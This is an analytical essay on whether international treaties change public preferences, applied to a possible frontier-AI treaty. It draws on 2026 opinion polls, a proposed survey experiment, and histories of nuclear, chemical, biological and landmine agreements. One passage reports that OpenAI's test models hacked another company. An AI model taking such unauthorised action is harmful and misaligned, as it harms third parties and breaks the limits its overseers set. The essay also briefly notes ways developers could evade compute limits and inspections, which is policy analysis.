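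For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about military uses of AI. Respondents rated six uses, three with lethal force and three without. Each set of three included an AI that advised humans, one that acted under human control, and one that acted alone. Lethal AI that acted alone was the least popular use in every country.

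A norm or treaty against fully autonomous weapons could be popular without doing much to restrain military AI as a whole, because these weapons are only part of what armies want from AI. People who objected in principle to machines deciding to kill were less supportive of fully autonomous killing, but that objection had little to do with their views on other military uses. Support for military AI was higher among people who thought AI was generally beneficial and among those with hawkish views on foreign policy.

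Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to support military AI less. They found the opposite, and suggest that some people may see military AI as a strategic necessity because of those risks. This complicates the theory that norms of restraint spread through fear of AI, because a campaign that convinces people AI is dangerous could make some of them want a ban and others want their own army to have it first. In European countries, people who distrusted Russia also supported military AI more, which suggests that support depends on views of a rival as well as views of the technology.

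Jungherr and colleagues report that Horowitz and Maxey found some people oppose autonomous weapons on moral grounds, while others object only because of the results they expect. Evidence that the weapons worked well could persuade the second group to accept them. A treaty might slow that change by giving that group another reason to object, but the nine-country survey didn't test this.

### Did the events of 2026 change people's minds?

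Most of the September polls followed a few months of frightening news about AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its test models had hacked another company. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Politico began polling days later. If these events produced the support for limits, a treaty played no part in producing it, and the slow spread of a norm played little.

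But much of the support predates the summer of 2026. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that collects AI polls, lists a Gallup survey from September 2025 in which 80% of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. A month later, just under two thirds backed an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). That result isn't directly comparable with Politico's 48%, because Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing. But it does show that a pause could win a majority, at least when a campaign group asked.

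Repeating the same question is the best way to detect a change in opinion. Quinnipiac has done this, and nearly all the change it found came before the summer. In April 2025, 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026, the figure had risen to 55% (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). In September, after the hacking and the insiders' warnings, it was 53%.

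Fear for jobs may explain more of that earlier change than fear of extinction. Between the same two polls, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose 14 points to 70%. People who want limits to protect their jobs might lose interest in a treaty that restricted only the training of new models and let companies deploy today's models everywhere.

Still, the events of the summer may have changed opinion in ways the Quinnipiac question missed. The question was about daily life, so someone who had started to worry about rogue AI might give the same answer as before. People may also have come to care more about limits they already favoured, which could matter a great deal in an election without changing any of these percentages. Lundgren and Tallberg note that opinion on nuclear power has reacted strongly to major events, and they expect views on AI to change as people experience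 its effects.

Coxon's resignation probably added little to the 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill. Data for Progress published its results the day after he resigned, so it had probably finished most or all of its interviews before the news broke. The hacking incident and earlier warnings from insiders could still have contributed.

Some critics expect the fear to fade. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that the poll fitted the classic pattern of a technology panic, in which people hear frightening stories before they feel the benefits. He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. But in March, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that Americans' use of AI had increased while their views of it had become more negative.

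No treaty limiting frontier AI existed, so a treaty can't explain any of these changes, but the campaign for one may have contributed. The call for AI red lines and the Statement on Superintelligence both appeared in the autumn of 2025, between Quinnipiac's first two polls, and constructivists expect campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, to change minds before governments adopt formal rules. But job losses, new data centres and increasingly capable models were also in the news. We can't separate these causes unless pollsters also asked who had heard of the campaigns and whether those people had changed their minds more than others.

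### How an experiment could isolate a treaty's effect

None of the polls and experiments above randomly assigned who was told about an AI treaty. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning American adults to five groups. All the groups would read about the same limit on AI and the same drawbacks, such as slower medical research. The limit could be, for example, that no company may train a model above a certain size until an independent evaluator has cleared it. The groups would differ only in what they were told about an agreement and about China.

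| Group | Agreement on the limit | What respondents read about China |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | It will ignore the limit |
| B | None | It will keep to the limit |
| C | A treaty signed by the United States and 40 others, but not China | It will ignore the limit |
| D | A non-binding declaration that includes China | It will keep to the limit |
| E | A treaty that includes China | It will keep to the limit |

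In an invented example, support for the limit is 40% in group A, 55% in B, 43% in C, 56% in D and 60% in E. Support is 20 points higher in E, with a full treaty, than in A, with no agreement and an unrestrained China. But 15 of those points appear in B, where people expect China to hold back without an agreement, so campaigners who credited the treaty with all 20 would overstate its effect. The treaty adds 5 points when China keeps to the limit (E compared with B) and 3 when it doesn't (C compared with A). Making the agreement binding adds 4 points (E compared with D).

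Constructivists should be most interested in group C, because if support is higher there than in group A, expectations about China could hardly explain the difference. Lower support in C than in A would be backlash, perhaps because people resented a treaty that bound their country but not its competitor.

People in group E might not believe what they read and might think a treaty would make China's restraint last longer. That expectation would then explain part of the 5-point gap in support. To check, the researchers should ask everyone how likely China is to be keeping to the limit in two years. If group E gave higher estimates than group B, the researchers could run a follow-up experiment in which both groups read the same two-year forecast, and see whether the gap remained.

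Besides measuring support for the limit, the researchers would check for a change of preference by asking people to rank four results: both countries keep to the limit, only China does, only the United States does, or neither does. If a treaty raised support but did not change this ranking, it probably changed what people expected or thought possible. The researchers could also ask how dangerous people think it is to train larger models, and whether they think a president could secure such a limit. They could end the survey by inviting people to sign a letter to their member of Congress for or against the limit, which takes more commitment than ticking a box.

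Half of the people in groups C, D and E would then read a rebuttal before answering. In it, a senator might say that the text is too vague to bind the United States and that foreigners should not decide what American companies can build. If the treaty's effect disappeared among those who read the rebuttal, it would be unlikely to survive a real political campaign.

A month later, the researchers would ask everyone the same questions again, mixed with unrelated ones and without mentioning the agreement. If an AI accident had happened in the meantime, all five groups would have heard about it, so the accident alone would not create a difference between them. This is the design's main advantage over comparing polls taken before and after a treaty. An accident could still hide the treaty's effect if it pushed support so high that it could barely rise further.

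The experiment would have to be large. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s(1 − s) / d²

where s is the level of support and d is the difference to detect. The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. With support near 50%, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 1,570 people per group, or nearly 8,000 in all. If half the effect had faded after a month, detecting the remaining 2.5 points would take about 6,300 per group, and more to allow for people who dropped out or read the rebuttal. Most of the polls described here questioned between 1,000 and 2,200 people in each country, so even if they had randomised news of a treaty, they could easily have missed an effect of this size.

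If researchers present an imaginary treaty as real, they deceive people about a serious matter and have to correct the record afterwards, which would spoil the second interview. If they ask people to imagine the treaty, respondents may react less strongly than they would to real news. A smaller study could avoid both problems by telling a random half of respondents about the joint statement on AI safeguards that 22 national leaders had signed by late September 2026, then asking everyone about mandatory testing. Most Americans already favour testing, so support has little room to rise, and the study should also ask about a pause, which the statement does not propose.

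## What do weapons treaties show about changing preferences?

Governments have been signing weapons treaties for more than a century, so these treaties offer a longer record than AI polls. In that time, some publics and governments came to want certain weapons less, but the change often came before a treaty or without one. Some governments also signed bans on weapons they were still building.

### Is there a taboo on using nuclear weapons?

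No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, the threat of a nuclear attack in return. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that deterrence can't be the whole explanation, because the United States also held back against opponents that had no nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam and, in 1991, Iraq. She concludes from the records of American decisions that officials increasingly saw nuclear weapons as something a civilised country doesn't use.

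Some of the best evidence comes from leaders who resented the taboo on atomic weapons. Minutes of a March 1953 National Security Council meeting record President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that the taboo would have to be destroyed. They were speaking in private and had little reason to exaggerate, so the norm was probably a real obstacle. It had not changed what they wanted, but it restrained them because they expected allies and the public to object. Tannenwald thinks later officials came to share the norm, which would be a change of preference.

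Her cases also fit other explanations. North Vietnam had no bomb, but its Soviet ally did, and American officials worried about a wider war. In Iraq, nuclear weapons may not have been useful. Colin Powell, then the top American general, recalled in his memoirs that a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi forces found that badly damaging a single armoured division would take many small weapons. A country with the world's strongest conventional forces also has a selfish reason to discourage everyone from using nuclear weapons.

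However strong the taboo against using nuclear weapons is, a written ban did little to create it. No nuclear power has joined a treaty that prohibits all use of them. In November 2022, G20 members, including Russia, declared that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was inadmissible, but Russian officials had spent much of that year hinting that Russia might use them over the war in Ukraine.

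### Would Americans approve of a nuclear strike?

Americans have changed their minds about Hiroshima. In August 1945, 85% approved of the decision to drop the two atomic bombs, but by 2015 only 46% thought it had been the right thing to do, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). War on the Rocks gives more detailed answers from the same two years:

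| What the United States should have done | 1945 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Used no atomic bombs | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| Demonstrated a bomb over an unpopulated area | 13.8% | 31.6% |
| Dropped both bombs, as Truman did | 53.5% | 28.5% |
| Quickly used many more before Japan could surrender | 22.7% | 2.9% |

The fall from 85% to 46% is more than twice as large as most shifts in opinion that legal arguments have produced in survey experiments. But it took seventy years, during which wartime anger at Japan also faded. The question is also about a past war, and someone who regrets Hiroshima may still want to use nuclear weapons in a future one.

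In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested the public's aversion to using nuclear weapons with an invented crisis. Respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria, and chose whether to destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly varied the conventional strike's chance of success. When both strikes had a 90% chance, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear one. That share rose to 39% when the conventional strike's chance fell to 70%, and to 51% when it fell to 45%. Press and colleagues conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use, with few signs of a taboo.

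Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino then gave Americans a choice much like Truman's. In their July 2015 survey, Iran had attacked an American warship, Congress had declared war, and the president could either send troops to Tehran or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Stanford News reports that 60% would have approved of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. Sagan gave the same figure for a strike that killed 100,000 civilians, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017), so a death toll twenty times higher made little difference. A conventional attack designed to kill 100,000 civilians had even more support, which suggests a slight aversion to nuclear weapons in particular.

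In later experiments with the same story, the public was more cautious. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes surveys of 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024, in which about 70% of all choices were for continuing the ground war. That doesn't mean the taboo had grown stronger, because the methods differed. Respondents in 2024 chose between the war and the strike themselves, while the 60% measures approval of a president's decision. The 2024 respondents were also recruited from an online panel, in equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

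These surveys are more useful for showing what weakens restraint. They randomly varied how many American soldiers would die if the war went on. When the story didn't mention any deaths, about one person in seven chose the nuclear strike. When it predicted 40,000, half chose a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, and 36% chose one that would kill 2 million.

Some respondents also changed their minds when the researchers added an option. Among people who had first been offered only the strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6% chose it over the ground war. When the researchers added the smaller strike, total support for a nuclear attack rose to 40%. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Support for an AI ban also depends on the alternatives pollsters offer, but a true taboo should be less sensitive to them. If people hardly considered using nuclear weapons, a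 worse nuclear option shouldn't have made another one acceptable.

Legal arguments don't seem to reduce support for using nuclear weapons by much. Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, paired messages against nuclear use with competing messages in favour of it, as in a real debate. Most of the messages had modest effects that the opposing arguments could reverse. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects than a warning that an American strike would set a precedent and make strikes by other countries more likely. That warning lowered support even after people had heard the opposing arguments.

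The warning about precedent appeals to what other countries will do, so its strength supports the rival account of how norms work. Opponents of nuclear use in the 2013 experiment also seemed to worry mainly about precedent. An AI campaign might therefore persuade more Americans by arguing that breaking a limit would free China to break it too than by arguing that breaking a limit would be illegal.

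Not everyone accepts that surveys like these measure the taboo. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, calls their evidence impressive but argues that the research is theoretically flawed. One reason for caution is that the invented stories begin with a president seriously considering a strike, when much of the taboo has already failed. The norm may mostly operate earlier, by keeping such plans from reaching the president. An AI norm could likewise have a strong effect inside companies and ministries even if voters abandoned it under pressure.

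### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty make states want the bomb less?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons for the time being. All other members promise not to acquire them and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first fifty years, and no country managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

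That record could be largely a selection effect, with states joining because they had already decided against nuclear weapons. South Africa is the clearest case. It built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining in 1991, so membership can't explain its change of mind. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by using the other nuclear agreements each state had joined to estimate how much it favoured non-proliferation. They then compared NPT members with non-members whose estimated preferences were similar, and found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

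Their method improves on controlling only for wealth or rivalries, but it assumes that a state's other agreements reveal what it wants. A government that joins many agreements mainly to look respectable would bias the estimate. Iraq, for example, joined the NPT in 1969 but secretly worked on a bomb under Saddam Hussein. The data are also limited. Nearly every country has joined the NPT, and the few that never did, such as India, Israel and Pakistan, are unusual in other ways. Few states have seriously pursued a bomb since 1970. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 quantitative studies with varied results and asks whether statistics can settle the question at all.

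Even if the treaty did reduce proliferation, it may not have done so by changing preferences. According to CSIS's summary of Fuhrmann and Lupu's argument, the treaty works partly by giving states information about one another's behaviour, capabilities and intentions, which makes cheating riskier. The other mechanism is domestic politics, since leaders who break a treaty may have to answer to courts, legislators and voters at home. Both mechanisms give leaders a reason to comply without making them want nuclear weapons any less.

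Sweden is a better example of a change in what people wanted. It studied how to build a nuclear bomb in the 1950s, and in 1957 more Swedes favoured having one than opposed it. By the mid-1960s, after years of campaigning and a public argument that split the governing Social Democrats, a large majority was opposed. The bomb's cost and the hope of American help in a war were also reasons not to build one. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968, too late for the treaty to explain the change in opinion, but signing would have made the decision difficult for later governments to reverse.

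### A ban that every nuclear power rejects

Unlike the NPT, which let the great powers keep their nuclear weapons, the newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids all its members to develop, produce, possess or use them. In July 2017, 122 states concluded the treaty (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018, *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). More than 70 have since become full members, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has, nor has any member of NATO.

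The title of Sauer and Reveraert's article suggests that a treaty banning nuclear weapons might work through stigma. Its supporters hope that even if the nuclear powers don't join, the ban will make the weapons shameful and lead citizens to press their governments to give them up. An AI treaty signed without the United States or China would depend on the same effect, which makes the nuclear ban treaty the closest available comparison.

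*Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), by Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog, reports a survey of 1,333 people in Japan, whose government relies on American nuclear protection and opposes the treaty. About 75% wanted Japan to join and 18% were against. Neither policy arguments nor social pressure turned the majority against the treaty.

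Americans were easier to persuade. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, surveyed 1,219 of them and randomly assigned most to read a reason to oppose the nuclear ban treaty. Three groups each read a different argument that the US government had used: the country needs nuclear weapons as protection against other nuclear powers, the ban would undermine the norms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or the ban has weak enforcement and verification. A fourth group read that other people opposed the ban. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reproduced the main results from the original data and added separate figures for men and women.

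| Message against the treaty | Change in support for joining | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | −17.0 points | −7.5 | −27.6 |
| Norms of the NPT | −8.4 | +2.9 | −20.0 |
| Weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 | −17.1 | −21.9 |
| Other people's opposition | −10.4 | −4.2 | −17.6 |

Without any message, 58% of men and 72% of women supported joining, or around 65% overall. The arguments about security and weak enforcement therefore each brought support down to slightly below half. It is less certain which messages had the largest effects, because the margin of error on each overall effect is about 9 points. Daarstad and colleagues say the argument about the NPT made men more likely to support the treaty, but with only about 120 men in each group, the 3-point rise could easily be chance.

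One paragraph of official criticism therefore changed opinion by about as much as the strongest legal arguments have in American experiments. Critics could use the argument about verification just as easily against an AI treaty, and it was effective among Democrats, who are usually more willing to support such agreements. It would be harder to use against a treaty with inspectors.

Herzog and colleagues found that the messages barely changed respondents' existing opposition to nuclear weapons, even when respondents turned against the treaty. This weakens the case that treaties change preferences, because people can clearly change their opinion of a treaty without changing their opinion of what it bans. Citizens might come to like an AI treaty without wanting slower AI development, but a government could also discredit an AI treaty without making its citizens any less worried about AI.

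Neither experiment shows how much the ban treaty added to opposition to nuclear weapons, because no group answered as if the treaty didn't exist. The 75% support in Japan probably comes more from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and decades of survivors' testimony than from a treaty adopted in 2017. Despite that support, the Japanese government has not joined the treaty.

### Chemical weapons

States banned poison gas before they had used it in modern war. At The Hague in 1899, European governments declared that they would not fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and its defenders pointed out that cylinders were not projectiles. Both sides soon used gas, and by 1918 it had killed about 90,000 people.

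Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the failed declaration still mattered because it marked gas as a separate kind of weapon that needed special justification. High explosives killed far more people in the war, but no taboo developed against them. In 1925, governments tried again with the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas but not its possession. Many reserved the right to use gas against anyone who used it first.

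During the Second World War, the main powers had large stocks of gas but didn't use them on the battlefields of Europe. Price thinks the norm against gas helped, partly because armies that regarded it as illegitimate had not prepared properly to fight with it. President Roosevelt condemned gas and promised not to use it first, although the United States had signed but not ratified the Geneva Protocol. But each side could have retaliated by gassing the other's cities, which was a strong reason for restraint even without any moral objection.

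The violations suggest that fear of retaliation was a major reason governments refrained from using gas. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, when both countries were parties to the protocol, and Japan used gas in China. Iraq used it against Iran and against its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, and foreign governments did little. In each case, the victims could not easily respond in kind. A government that had come to find gas repugnant would have refrained even without the threat of retaliation.

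The later disarmament is harder to explain by deterrence, because countries gave up gas that they could have kept as a threat. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans possession as well as use, and gives an international organisation, the OPCW, the power to inspect. The convention has 193 members. In July 2023, the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the last that any member had declared. But the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of what they had, so the treaty extended to other countries and completed a decision that the two largest owners had made. Its deadlines and inspections also helped keep destruction going for three decades after the Cold War.

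Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Its government surrendered a declared stockpile, but international investigators later found that it kept using chlorine and sarin. Joining did not change what the government wanted, and it changed its conduct only briefly. The authorities who replaced that government in December 2024 have promised to help find the remaining chemical weapons. Western governments also accuse Russia, another member, of using choking agents against Ukrainian troops.

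Public support for a norm may not include support for enforcing it. In 2013, most Americans told pollsters that Syria's government had probably used chemical weapons, but most opposed air strikes to punish it.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits developing or possessing biological weapons. The United States, one of the two largest military powers, had already stopped wanting them by then. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, after advisers told him that they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued to his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that they might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. This looks like the kind of persuasion that constructivists describe, in which a respected expert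 argues in private, and it changed policy before there was a treaty.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and served as one of its three depositaries. At about the same time, it greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

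The cover story suggests that Soviet leaders feared the consequences of being caught breaking the norm. But they hadn't accepted it as a guide to what they should want, and some people inside the programme had never believed that the other side had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited American sites in 1991, almost twenty years into the treaty, and found no sign of a weapons programme.

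The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly 190 members but no inspection body. Negotiations to add verification collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Most members' compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because few of them ever wanted biological weapons, and without inspections nobody can be sure that those that might want them are complying.

### Landmines, and why five countries left the ban

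The landmine treaty of 1997 has influenced countries that never joined it. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, but only about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. The United States did not join because it wanted an exception for Korea, but it has used almost no anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. Some of this restraint came before the treaty, as Congress stopped exports of the mines in 1992. The norm was evidently not strong enough to settle American policy, which has changed with the president. Barack Obama limited use of the mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 and then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

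In 2025, the treaty began to lose members. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving in March because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown, and Finland announced two weeks later that it also intended to leave. The Finnish parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. Withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice, so the three Baltic states had left by the end of December 2025, Finland left in January 2026 and Poland left in February. About 160 members remain.

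Ukraine can't withdraw while it is at war, because under the treaty a country that is at war when its six months' notice ends stays bound until the war is over. In July 2025, Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty instead, and other members objected that the text doesn't allow this.

The five countries that left would probably still prefer a Europe without mines. But they had come to think a Russian invasion was more likely, which made it riskier to do without a weapon that might slow one. On that reading, the withdrawals don't show that the norm had failed to change preferences. They do show its limits, because a government that found mines as unacceptable as poison gas would have looked for other ways to defend its border. The departing governments promised to keep protecting civilians, so they were still justifying their decision in the treaty's terms.

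### When did written norms hold?

Written norms held best where countries gave up little by following them. Gas was awkward to use, biological weapons were unattractive to a country with a nuclear arsenal, and mines mattered less to European armies that expected to fight abroad. In the survey experiments, support for a nuclear strike likewise rose as more American soldiers' lives were at stake. A norm seems to strengthen the case for restraint somewhat, but a large enough threat can outweigh it. This could also happen with an AI treaty if voters came to believe that their country was about to lose an important race.

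Norms also lasted longer where people at home had argued for them for many years. Norway and Finland both border Russia, but only Norway has stayed in the landmine treaty. Norway hosted the 1997 conference where states agreed the text and has helped lead the campaign since, while Finland did not join until 2012. The two countries differ in other ways too, such as the length of their borders with Russia, which is about 200 kilometres for Norway and more than 1,300 for Finland. Still, the contrast fits the ban-treaty experiments, in which majority support withstood criticism in Japan, which has atomic-bomb survivors and a peace movement, but not always in the United States.

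Secrecy made it easy for governments to sign weapons treaties without changing their aims. Inspections could not make the Soviet Union or Syria dislike the weapons they had, but they could make lying harder and reassure honest governments. They help mainly by changing what governments expect their rivals to do. A government that believes its rivals are complying also has less reason to abandon its own preference for restraint.

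None of these cases measures public opinion in a way that isolates the effect of signing a treaty. Where the order of events is clear, preferences usually changed first. Swedes turned against the bomb before the NPT, and Nixon gave up biological weapons before the convention banning them. The treaties' more visible effect was to make decisions harder to undo. Finland had to hold a parliamentary vote and wait six months before it could leave the landmine treaty, and by then it had destroyed about a million mines.

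## How well do weapons analogies fit frontier AI?

Some of the ways frontier AI differs from mines, gas and warheads make it harder for a norm of restraint to form, and others make it harder for governments to keep an agreement they have signed.

### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the 1940s, when scientists and governments first argued about how to control the bomb. Others borrow deterrence theory, treat nuclear treaties and agencies as models, or adapt the safety rules for nuclear power stations. OpenAI's leaders also used the comparison in 2023, when they proposed an oversight body for superintelligence similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

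Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful, for example as a warning, even where the technologies differ. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of dangerous nuclear work, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in the American lead, and China might see an American plan for an AI pause the same way. The comparison can also make bold proposals respectable, because serious people once made equally bold proposals about nuclear weapons.

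None of the four groups of works in the review is about whether a treaty changes what people want, but the differences Hatz lists are relevant to that question. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced a consensus about its dangers.

### Banning development instead of use

The nuclear taboo and the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas both apply to use. Violations usually leave victims, and most people can recognise a violation. A ban on training more powerful models would apply much earlier, to something that looks like ordinary work in a data centre. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons also ban development, but most people already condemned the use of those weapons. Few people condemn the use of AI, so a norm against developing it would be harder to establish. Campaigners would have to persuade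 people that it is wrong to build a better version of a tool they use every day.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a ban on use would be easier to explain but much harder to enforce. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers have no reliable way to prove that they have deleted every copy.

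An AI agreement would therefore be less able to survive a violation. The norm against poison gas survived gas attacks at Ypres, in Ethiopia and in Syria, and inspectors could later watch governments destroy their stockpiles. A government that broke a limit on AI training might produce a dangerous model that it could copy and hide indefinitely.

### A disaster that hasn't happened

Earlier campaigners against weapons could point to Hiroshima's survivors, gassed soldiers and children who had lost legs to mines. The disaster that many AI campaigners fear most, losing control of a superintelligent system, has no victims yet. The lack of victims mainly makes it harder for a norm to form.

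States have occasionally banned a weapon before it had many victims. In 1995, they agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, which no army had yet used widely. But nobody doubted that such lasers could blind people, and armies could do without them. With frontier AI, experts still disagree about whether loss of control is a realistic danger.

The lack of victims could also weaken an agreement after governments signed it. If a pause worked, no catastrophe would happen, and each year without one could make it easier for the pause's opponents to argue that the danger had been exaggerated.

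### A product that companies want to sell

A government that gives up one weapon can usually rely on others. A limit on frontier AI would also affect medicine, software and scientific research, giving many more people a reason to oppose it. Barnett expects opposition to grow as people come to depend on AI and investors pay for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. He would let people keep using existing models, which should make restraint less of a sacrifice. Even so, AI's commercial value weakens both the norm and the agreement, because a country that cheated could gain profits as well as military power.

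Among the weapons treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for restricting AI. Some ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so the convention lets inspectors visit civilian factories. American chemical manufacturers supported it, but poison gas was not an important part of their business, whereas more capable models are the core business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

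Private ownership also makes a norm harder to establish. Barnett argues that AI company leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and have much to gain from building it. He expects the companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation, and to use their own AI systems to influence public opinion.

But private companies could make an agreement easier to keep. Their employees change jobs, talk to journalists and sign open letters, as more than a thousand did in July 2026. Scientists in the secret Soviet biological weapons programme could not safely do any of this. This advantage would disappear if a government moved the work into a military laboratory.

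### A limit that keeps moving

Anthrax is as deadly now as it was in 1972, so the convention that banned it as a weapon that year still covers the right thing. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls every year, by a factor of between 3 and 60 according to estimates Barnett cites. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, then at the slowest rate about 370 of the same chips would be enough after three years. At the fastest, three chips would be enough after two years.

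Developers could get around a limit on training in other ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they can give a finished model more computing power while it works on a problem, or train a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. They can also fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training.

Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and a reluctant country could walk out of each new negotiation. Having to lower the limit repeatedly mainly makes an agreement harder to keep, but it also complicates the norm, because a precise rule, the kind that worked best in Wallace's torture survey, would soon be out of date.

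The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with new chemicals by covering any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a list. An AI treaty could similarly ban any model above a certain level of danger. A chemist can test the toxicity of a small sample, but Barnett points out that nobody knows exactly what an AI system will be able to do before its developers train it.

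### What inspectors can count and what they can't

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, meaning the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. Three are technical. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do, while devices outside them could intercept the data they exchange or measure the power they use. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Governments could start using these three fairly soon, but it is unclear how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until engineers improve them substantially.

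Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor. A few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But chips give off no radiation, so a hidden stock of them would be harder to detect than nuclear material.

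Algorithms are much harder to monitor. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations used in two AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, a common AI chip. Scher calls clusters that small "effectively undetectable". Inspectors would be more likely to catch research that requires large-scale testing. They could also monitor the researchers, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including resident auditors, automated code reviews and sting operations.

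He also makes an informal guess that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level. Researchers would fear prison, investors would withdraw, and the work would probably carry a stigma. If the stigma took hold, a norm could help where inspectors can't, because fewer people would work in secret and more would report those who did. It would help less if AI systems did most of the research, since they are easy to copy and harder to detect than people.

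A warning from inspectors is useful only if the other side has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind it. Neither trains better models during the pause, but the computing power available to them doubles every six months. If the rival started cheating at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it started two years later, it would need less than six months, because it would have far more chips.

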